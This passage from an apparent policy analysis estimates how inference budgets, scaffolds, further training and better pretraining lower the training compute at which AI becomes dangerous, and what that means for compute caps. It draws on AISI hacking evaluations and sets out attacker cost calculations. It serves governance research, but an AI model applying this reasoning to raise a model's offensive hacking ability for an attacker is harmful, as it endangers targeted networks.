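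Brown and colleagues found better exchange rates when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which in effect assumes a perfect checker. For the same total inference compute, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved more problems than one with 70 billion on two sets of math word problems and one of formal proofs. On these sets, the smaller model needed no extra inference compute to match the larger one, and it took about a ninth of the training compute if both trained on the same amount of text. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always solved more problems for the same inference compute.

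*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405-billion-parameter model on competition math. The best method depended heavily on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. The checker is itself a trained model, so the total training compute should include the compute used to train it. Small models may also have learned from the outputs of larger ones, so inference compute probably explains only part of the result.

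### Rates for current models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most direct recent estimate. It groups published benchmark results by the model's training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models in one group needed about 111,000 tokens, while the best models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The article reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.

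Both numbers count tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token. If a tenfold cut in training compute comes from reducing parameters and training text by the same factor, the model has about a third as many parameters, and the factor of 14 in tokens becomes about 4.5 in FLOP. Such a low rate would make inference a very good substitute for training, but the evidence for it is weak because the groups contain models from different companies and years, so they differ in post-training as well as training compute.

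Ruiloba Portilla also compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released on the same day. The larger one, with nine times the training compute, scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model, so giving both models more inference compute widened the gap. On an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more.

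### Hacking agents with larger budgets

The best evidence on a dangerous skill comes from *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. An average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so almost any attacker could afford the larger budgets.

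A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the gain by how long tasks take humans. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14. With the smaller budget, this length had been doubling every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so using 20 times as many tokens increased task length by roughly as much as a year of new models.

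This can't be turned into an exchange rate between training and inference compute, because companies don't publish the training compute of most of these models, and a year of progress includes better methods as well as more compute. But it does show that a danger estimate can be very misleading if the inference budget is too small. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's tests with larger budgets, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that neither model could carry out the attack.

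Longer tasks take more tokens. On AISI's hacking tasks and METR's programming tasks, even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed thousands for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. AISI estimates that week-long tasks need billions. An inference budget therefore roughly limits how long an attack an agent can finish, whatever its training, although more efficient models could raise that limit.

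### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest well-documented use of inference on a single task is probably OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Its agents settled a famous open question in mathematics by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. The group sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

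These attempts were not independent. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

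OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used, the size of the model or the exact cost. Its executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

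The formula of 2N FLOP per token gives a rough estimate of the compute. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Reading tokens also takes compute, and agents often read far more than they write. Even at 40 tokens read for each one written, about the ratio of the bug-fixing agent described earlier, the total would be about 10^25 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Storing and reusing earlier calculations would reduce the total further.

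The result can't show how much training the inference replaced, because the model was new and, in OpenAI's words, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", and OpenAI reported no comparison with a weaker model on the same budget or with the new model working alone. The result shows that a developer will spend millions of dollars on one answer and that the agents can make use of that much inference. But at this scale the exchange is expensive. If r were 30, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need 30 times the inference, costing nearly $200 million.

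### Where extra inference stops helping

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI raised the token limit on five tests unrelated to hacking and averaged the gains over six models. The last column of the table shows each gain per tenfold increase in the limit.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
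| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software bugs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores look almost flat because the token limit rose so little. The estimate of 9 points is rough for the same reason, but scores for all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. HealthBench is the clear exception, since its scores barely rose with 600 times as many tokens.

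The model has no program to check its medical advice, so thinking for longer does little to help it correct mistakes. Yet HealthBench scores gained the most from running the model ten times instead of once, but only because AISI counted the best of the ten runs, which a user without the answer key couldn't have identified.

Missing knowledge sets a harder limit. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, a family of small open models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the eight models solved any. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If a model's chance of success on each attempt is practically zero, no practical number of attempts will help. Search tools can supply missing facts, as Toolformer showed, but they can't easily supply the skill to use those facts.

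In "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stopped making progress within its budget of 100 million tokens. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro got even less far in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A full run cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so about 71 V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run. Those 71 runs would help only if V4-Pro sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls. AISI couldn't tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty sustaining a long task.

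Even where more inference compute keeps helping, each further gain takes more of it. If every doubling adds 3 points, raising a success rate from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says that inference compute can be exchanged for training compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla likewise found that scores leveled off with more tokens in every period studied, though newer models generally kept improving up to higher token counts. So a very small model can't reach every dangerous capability through inference alone, but a model trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the usual threshold might.

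### One success or many

Whether an attacker has enough inference compute to make up for less training compute depends on how often the model has to succeed. Sometimes one success is enough. An attacker who uses the model to find a flaw in widely used software and write a working exploit can copy that exploit without running the model again. But the model has to keep running if the attacker wants it to break into thousands of different networks or do the work of a large research staff.

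Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do a dangerous task with 10^19 FLOP of inference. If r = 30, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP of inference to do the same task. One H100 chip running at full speed would take about 80 hours, which would cost less than $400 at the rental price in Wei and colleagues' experiment. At realistic speeds, the cost would perhaps be a few times higher. A cap on training compute that blocks only the larger model therefore does little to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

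For a million such tasks, the smaller model needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP of inference, more than GPT-4.5 took to train. The larger model would need only 10^25 FLOP. Including training, the smaller model uses less compute up to about 310,000 tasks. Beyond that, the cap increases the total compute needed for the attacks and forces the attacker to use many chips, which are harder to hide.

The best way to run the model also depends on the attacker's goal. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The short runs use 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. An attacker who only wants many victims would therefore use short runs and move on from the difficult targets. But short runs might never succeed against a particular, well-defended target, so an attacker set on that target may have to pay for long ones.

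An estimate of danger-onset compute therefore needs a different inference budget for each kind of danger. The budget is perhaps millions of dollars for a single success by a well-funded group, but only a few dollars per task for large-scale attacks. If the price of a given capability keeps falling as fast as Epoch AI reports, an attack that is too expensive to repeat thousands of times today may soon be affordable at that scale.

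## How combined enhancements shift the danger estimate

An attacker with a stolen model can give it a better scaffold, extra training and a large inference budget all at once. The model's developer may also have used better pretraining methods than the ones assumed in the danger estimate. The simplest way to work out the combined effect is to treat each improvement as a shift in danger-onset compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and add up the shifts. If L is the base-10 logarithm of danger-onset compute, then

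L_new = L_old − (s_scaffold + s_training + s_inference + s_pretraining)

Each s is the base-10 logarithm of a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), so a gain of 10 is a shift of 1 and a gain of 3 is a shift of about 0.5. The training term covers everything that changes the weights after pretraining.

Adding shifts in orders of magnitude is the same as multiplying compute-equivalent gains (CEGs). If a scaffold has a CEG of 3 and reinforcement learning has a CEG of 10, a model with both should have a CEG of 30, which lowers the threshold by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. This is correct only if each enhancement gives the same gain with or without the other, which is plausible when they fix unrelated weaknesses, such as missing facts and careless arithmetic.

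Enhancements often fix the same weakness. A scaffold can make a model write a plan before it acts, but reasoning training also teaches models to plan, so using both improves a model by less than the sum of their separate gains. Adding a scaffold can even make a model worse. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models on problems about where competing sellers should locate, and found that imposing reasoning steps lowered the performance of a model that already reasoned by itself.

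One enhancement can also make another stronger. In *Humains-Junior* (2025), a scaffold that imposed structured reasoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's factual accuracy by 5 points. After fine-tuning, the model with the scaffold scored 5.4 points above its original level. *Humains-Junior* did not test the fine-tuned model without the scaffold, so some of that improvement may come from the fine-tuning alone.

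### Testing enhancements together and apart

Telling these cases apart takes four tests: one with neither enhancement, one with each alone, and one with both. The interaction is then

both − first alone − second alone + neither

The interaction between two enhancements is their combined effect minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero if the effects add, negative if they overlap and positive if they strengthen each other. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) used this formula on an agent that could draw on stored facts and stored skills. The facts alone raised its success rate by 0.7 percentage points and the skills alone lowered it by 2.5, but together they raised it by 3.5. The interaction was 5.3 points, although with 600 trials per combination this could be due to chance.

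Measuring gains in percentage points can make enhancements falsely appear to overlap or reinforce each other. On the S-curve from earlier, ten times more compute raises a score from 50% to 73%. Two enhancements, each worth ten times more compute, would together raise it to 88%. One adds 23 points and the two together add 38, which looks like overlap even though the shifts simply add. Starting from 5%, each alone adds about 7.5 points and the two together add 23, which looks like reinforcement. Comparing the odds of success is fairer, because on this curve each enhancement multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting score.

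*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo et al., 2026) provides the clearest case of overlap. It tested how well GPT-5.2 translated 400 graduate-level theorems from ordinary mathematical English into the language of the proof checker Lean, with every combination of three tools. The table shows the results for two of the tools.

| Tools | Faithful translations |
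|---|---|
| None | 19.75% |
| Search for Lean definitions | 33% |
| Error messages from Lean | 61.25% |
| Both | 62% |

Adding the separate gains would give 74.5%, and multiplying the odds would give 76%. The combined score falls short of both, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Error messages seem to give the model most of the information it would otherwise have looked up. The third tool, a smaller model specialized in this kind of translation, lowered the score to 60.5% when added to the other two.

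How much the gains from different enhancements overlap can depend on the model. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated email, calendar and document tasks, with and without two scaffold additions, guides to the software and a general set of instructions. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the gains roughly added up. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, either addition alone raised the success rate from near zero to about 55–60%, and the other then added little. The remaining tasks may have been too hard for these two models.

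*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions that required several lookups, the sum of the parts' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores. Tools accounted for most of the differences and some of the other effects were negative, so the close fit doesn't mean that adding parts raises scores. Over ten repetitions, the model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Adding reflection to tools lowered this model's score by 0.07 but, in a single run, raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score by the same amount.

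Different scaffolds can fix partly different errors, though, as they did in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), where stronger models designed scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. In the setting with the largest gap, these scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 31 points, compared with 17 for scaffolds it designed for itself. The size of the scaffold shift can therefore depend on which stronger models the attacker can access.

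### Reinforcement learning combined with inference

The gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts overlap because both help with problems that a model already solves occasionally. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of AIME problems solved by 8.3 percentage points when the model had 8 attempts at each, but by only 1.2 points when it had 128. On a programming test, the gain at 128 attempts was still 5 points. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so lucky guesses are more common with many attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions, where the advantage from reinforcement learning was large up to 64 attempts but had narrowed at 256.

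Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, original models overtook versions trained with reinforcement learning. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether this pattern could be due to chance. Of nine public models retested at common length limits, none showed a statistically reliable reversal after correction for the number of tests. Tight limits also distorted the comparison by cutting off the original models' longer answers. With a more generous limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their originals at between 11 and about 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss at up to 128 attempts.

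In a separate experiment, Yang compared a small model with copies of it trained in different ways. Four copies trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the original when given around 200 attempts, but a copy fine-tuned on examples stayed ahead even with 4,096. An estimate that allows an attacker hundreds of attempts should therefore subtract less training compute for reinforcement learning, but not necessarily for fine-tuning.

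Longer reasoning interacts with reinforcement learning in the opposite way, since the training makes extra thinking more useful.

Better pretraining can also increase the gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with up to a billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Over the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added roughly the same amount to a model's score, and this amount was larger for models pretrained on more games. A billion-parameter model trained on math text showed the same pattern. If this pattern holds for larger models, better pretraining lowers danger-onset compute both directly and by making later training more effective.

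### A discount for overlap

Testing every combination is impractical, since ten enhancements already have 1,024. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, instead use a simple discount. They sort the shifts from largest to smallest and count each one less than the one before:

total shift = s₁ + 0.6 s₂ + 0.36 s₃ + 0.216 s₄ + …

Their estimates of the average CEG in late 2023 were 16 for tools, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding, 161 for choosing among solutions and 169 for fine-tuning data. Multiplying these gives about 860 million. With the 0.6 discount for overlap, the total is about 45,000, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. But the 0.6 is a guess. Using 0.3 instead gives about 1,200, and 0.8 gives 2.4 million, so uncertainty about overlap alone changes the total by more than three orders of magnitude.

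Lifland and colleagues settled on 0.6 partly because two scaffolds had combined better than they expected. On a question-answering test, they estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct, 400 for the tree-search agent LATS, and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product. This may not be evidence that the gains multiply, because Davidson and colleagues got the same figure of 400 by comparing LATS with ReAct. If Lifland and colleagues' 400 reflects the same comparison, it already measures a gain on top of ReAct.

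Measuring each enhancement with the previous ones already in place avoids most of this problem. Davidson and colleagues did this for the programming system AlphaCode. Six improvements to its fine-tuning and its choice of solutions had a combined CEG of more than 6. With these in place, taking 1,000 times as many samples had a CEG of more than 100. Multiplying the two gives a total of more than 600, provided the first gain is as large for bigger models. However, the two figures depend on the order, because taking more samples might have had a smaller or larger CEG without the other improvements.

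### An illustrative danger distribution

The following example uses invented numbers. L has a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1, as in the curve from the first section, so the median estimate of danger-onset compute is 10^27 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is two standard deviations below the mean. The chance that danger begins at or below the cap is therefore 2.3%.

Suppose the old estimate assumed no enhancements and older pretraining methods. The shifts are 0.3 for scaffolding, 0.5 for further training, 0.5 for inference and 0.2 for pretraining methods, which add up to 1.5. Each has a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total shift is

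√(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5

The new mean is 27 − 1.5 = 25.5. If the total shift is also independent of the old estimate, the new standard deviation is

√(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118

The cap is now (25.5 − 25) / 1.118 = 0.447 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance that danger begins at or below the cap is 33%.

If the threshold falls by another 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for two years, the mean drops to 24.5. With the spread unchanged, the cap is then 0.447 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that the threshold lies below the cap is 67%.

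| Estimate | Median (FLOP) | Standard deviation | Chance of danger at or below 10^25 FLOP | Cap for a 5% chance (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10^27 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Shift of exactly 1.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1 | 31% | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Shift of 1.5 ± 0.5 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.118 | 33% | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Two years later | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.118 | 67% | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Most of the rise from 2.3% to 33% comes from moving the curve. Uncertainty about the shift adds only 2 points at this cap, but it lowers the cap by more than a third for a policymaker who will accept only a 5% chance of danger.

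The errors in the four shifts may not be independent. If performance on the dangerous task is unusually hard to improve by any method, all four estimates are too high. If the errors are perfectly correlated, their standard deviations add to 1, compared with 0.5 if they are independent. The chance of danger at or below 10^25 FLOP is then 36%, and the 5% cap falls to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Some real proposals set caps below 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the strict threshold in the AI safety nonprofit's draft treaty slightly below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. In the example, the shift raises the chance of danger at or below 4 × 10^24 FLOP from 0.8% to 21%.

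Tests of existing models can rule out part of the curve. Suppose testers show convincingly that no model trained with 10^25 FLOP has the dangerous capability with current methods. The 33% chance that the threshold is already at or below the cap then drops to zero for now. But if the threshold falls by exactly one order of magnitude over the next two years, the cap will fail if the threshold is now between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The original curve gives that range a probability of 34.5%, out of the 67.3% that remains after the tests, so the chance that the cap fails within two years is 34.5 / 67.3, or 51%.

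### Changing the assumptions

If the enhancements overlap, the total shift is smaller. Applying the 0.6 discount to the four shifts in the example gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.11 + 0.04, or about 0.95. With the same uncertainty, the chance of danger at or below 10^25 FLOP falls from 33% to 17%. If the enhancements instead strengthen each other and the total shift is 2, the chance is 50%.

The shift may also be smaller for models trained with less compute, in which case the estimate depends on the shift at the cap. Suppose the shift is 1.5 orders of magnitude at 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP and falls by 0.5 for every tenfold reduction in compute. At a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the shift is 1.25, so an enhanced model performs like an unenhanced one trained with 10^26.25 FLOP, and the chance that it is dangerous is 25%. The smaller shift makes much more difference at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, where the chance is 2%, compared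 with 9% if the shift were 1.5 at every scale.

The chess results are some evidence for this pattern, and pretraining methods may follow it too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% (in logarithmic terms) of the efficiency gains they reconstructed up to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. Distillation is an important exception, because a small model can gain a lot from a stronger teacher.

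Some enhancements may not work at all below a certain scale. If this minimum is above the cap for every enhancement, and better pretraining methods don't help below the cap either, the chance of danger at or below 10^25 FLOP stays at 2.3%. If the minimum is below the cap, the chance is still 33%. A policymaker who thinks the two cases are equally likely should use the average, about 18%. A cap just under the minimum would be very effective, but DeepSeek's experience with reinforcement learning on small models suggests the minimum can fall when someone finds a better starting model.

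Enhancements may also be limited in how much they can improve any one model. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it. They conclude that the total shift for GPT-2 on that task must be less than four orders of magnitude. This rules out some of the largest totals obtained by multiplying separate gains, but such a limit would not affect the example, where the shift is only 1.5 orders of magnitude.

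### Counting the same gain twice

An estimator can easily count an enhancement twice by subtracting a shift that the original estimate already included. Suppose the median of 10^27 FLOP was based on recent reasoning models in good scaffolds. That estimate already includes the shifts for scaffolding and further training, leaving only 0.5 orders of magnitude for extra inference and 0.2 for pretraining methods to subtract. The mean of log10 FLOP is then 26.3, with a standard deviation of 1.06, and the chance of danger at or below 10^25 FLOP is 11%. Subtracting all four shifts would wrongly give 33%.

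Two adjustments can also include the same gain. Epoch AI's CEG of about 10 for reasoning models covers both the training and the longer thinking that the training makes useful. Subtracting one order of magnitude for this CEG and another half an order of magnitude for longer thinking therefore counts the longer thinking twice.

A weak starting point makes an enhancement look more valuable than it will be to someone who already uses good methods. In one case from Davidson and colleagues, a model wrote its own programming exercises and trained on the correct solutions, which gave a CEG of more than 22. But the baseline models had no special training in programming, and the gain over a stronger baseline would be smaller. Models in *ClawsBench* similarly started with near-zero scores because they lacked basic information about how to use the software. OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which supplies some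 of this information itself, raised GPT-5.4's score by 29 points when the model had neither the guides nor the instructions. When models had both, switching to a scaffold from the model's own developer changed scores by at most 6 points across the four comparisons.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a shift because the estimate seems to include current methods, even though the testers used a weak scaffold or a small token budget.

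### What an estimate has to state

To avoid both mistakes, an estimator has to state four things along with the number:

- The date. This fixes which methods existed and which stronger models an attacker could learn from or use to design a scaffold.
- The permitted enhancements. These include the scaffold, the tools and any further training, with a limit on its compute. The estimator should also say whether the FLOP figure counts that training and which pretraining methods it assumes.
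- The inference budget. This means tokens or dollars per attempt, the number of attempts, and whether the attacker can tell which attempt worked.
- The dangerous task. "Hacking" is too vague, because the threshold depends on the target, the help available and how often the model has to succeed.

A complete estimate might read: "The median estimate of the pretraining compute a model needs for a 50% chance of breaking into this simulated corporate network at least once in ten attempts, at $100 each, is 10^26 FLOP. This assumes scaffolds and pretraining methods that are public as of December 2026, and up to 10^23 FLOP of further training." Someone who wants to allow $10,000 per attempt can adjust this estimate for the extra inference without subtracting the effects of the scaffold and the further training a second time.

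## Whether an estimate indexed to training FLOP can stay stable over time

An estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous needs a date because methods keep improving. Developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute and to get more capability from existing models. Both lower that threshold. A government can respond to the first by lowering its cap on training compute, but the second also affects models trained years ago.

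### Two kinds of drift

Let L be the base-10 logarithm of danger-onset compute, as before. Suppose that better pretraining methods lower it by g orders of magnitude a year, and that better fine-tuning, scaffolds and uses of inference compute lower it by h. A pretraining method helps a model only if it exists when the pretraining starts, while the other improvements can come at any time afterwards. For a model pretrained T years from now and used U years from now,

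L(T, U) = L_0 − gT − hU

Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP today, that g is 0.5 and that h is 0.3. New models benefit from both kinds of progress, so 10^25 FLOP will be enough to train a dangerous one after 1 / 0.8 years, or 15 months. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today benefits only from the later improvements and becomes dangerous after 1 / 0.3 years, or 40 months. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would therefore need lowering within 15 months. But if the weights of today's models are public, lowering the cap can't stop those models from becoming dangerous about two years after that.

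The GLM-5 series, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows both kinds of drift. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that changing how the model relates the tokens of a long text to each other significantly reduced the cost of training and inference. GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 about two months later. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, these two models share a base model, and every gain came from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, a similar test with 869 tasks, the number solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected.

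An estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, if based on tests of GLM-5.2 in June, could have been too high by August because of extra post-training, with no extra pretraining. GLM-5.2's improvement also limits what one can conclude from OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss better at hacking, which had little effect, because GLM-5.2 had already been through extensive post-training and still gained a lot from more. Z.ai didn't disclose how much compute the extra post-training took, so the size of the shift under a cap on all training compute is unknown.

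### How fast training becomes more efficient

Most published rates describe the first kind of drift. The standard historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard tests of text prediction. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token becomes more useful every year:

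N_eff = N × e^(uY) and D_eff = D × e^(vY)

Here Y is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the rates of improvement. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given prediction error falls at the combined rate u + v. The median estimate was that this compute halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time.

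That estimate covers pretraining only. Anson Ho's newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), covers all training, including post-training. Ho's best guess is a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. One piece of evidence is that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Ho converts this into a 2- to 5-fold fall each year.

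MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates only how fast the compute needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. For each score, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any model before them. Depending on how one combines the lines for different scores, the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The post's forecast for the following year, which also takes other evidence into account, is a fall of about 20-fold.

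| Source | Progress measured | Fall in compute per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 28 months |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 months |
| MIRI | Catching up, all training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 months |

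The range for Gundlach and colleagues covers only the effect of changing the difference in slope between their two main curves by 25%. Epoch AI calculated the very wide range for Ho and colleagues later, from updated data.

These figures are uncertain. Developers rarely publish training compute, so a single pair of models can imply an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. In their statistical model, Ho and colleagues assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than they estimated. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post thought that its figure was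 too high, but that the usual threefold estimate was too low because it leaves out distillation and post-training.

Published rates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that look almost identical: the one from Ho and colleagues, a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, and about 3-fold from *The Price of Progress* (2025). But *The Price of Progress* uses the prices of open-weight models to measure how fast the compute needed to run a model on a given problem falls. That decline matters for danger too, because an attacker with a fixed inference budget can do more each year, but it doesn't independently confirm a rate for training.

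Distillation can spread a dangerous ability from an existing model but is unlikely to produce the first model that has it. The catch-up rate therefore probably overstates how fast the threshold falls before the first dangerous model appears, but it is the better guide afterwards.

The second kind of drift has no reliable measured rate yet. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend, and the only annual figure it lists for post-training is Anthropic's informal guess of 3-fold. An estimator can use that guess or assume a wide range.

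### The gap between closed and open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show how soon a capability spreads beyond the lab that first reached it. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months before GLM-5.2.

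The gap in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3.

All of these comparisons use models that the public can access. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months and very likely have much better models in-house. Open models therefore trail the best existing models by more than the gap between release dates.

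A gap in months doesn't show that the open models used less training compute. For hacking, too little data has been published to tell whether they did. Epoch AI's database gave no training compute for GLM-5 in May 2026, and the developers of the closed models that GLM-5.3 caught up with haven't published those models' training compute. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. If it uses the same share of them for each token as DeepSeek-V3-Base and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The closed models may have used only slightly more than that or ten times as much, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP.

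The evidence is better for general ability. Epoch AI lists training compute for several open models that scored close to an older closed model on Epoch's capabilities index.

| Open model | Score | Training FLOP | Earlier closed model | Score | Training FLOP | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 8 |
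| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 120 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 11 |

The first pair is the most reliable. Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and Grok 4 seems to have been unusually inefficient. If the figure for GPT-5 is off by as much as a factor of 30 in either direction, the last ratio could be anywhere from 0.4 to 340. Still, these open models probably used several times less compute than the closed models they matched, perhaps ten times less.

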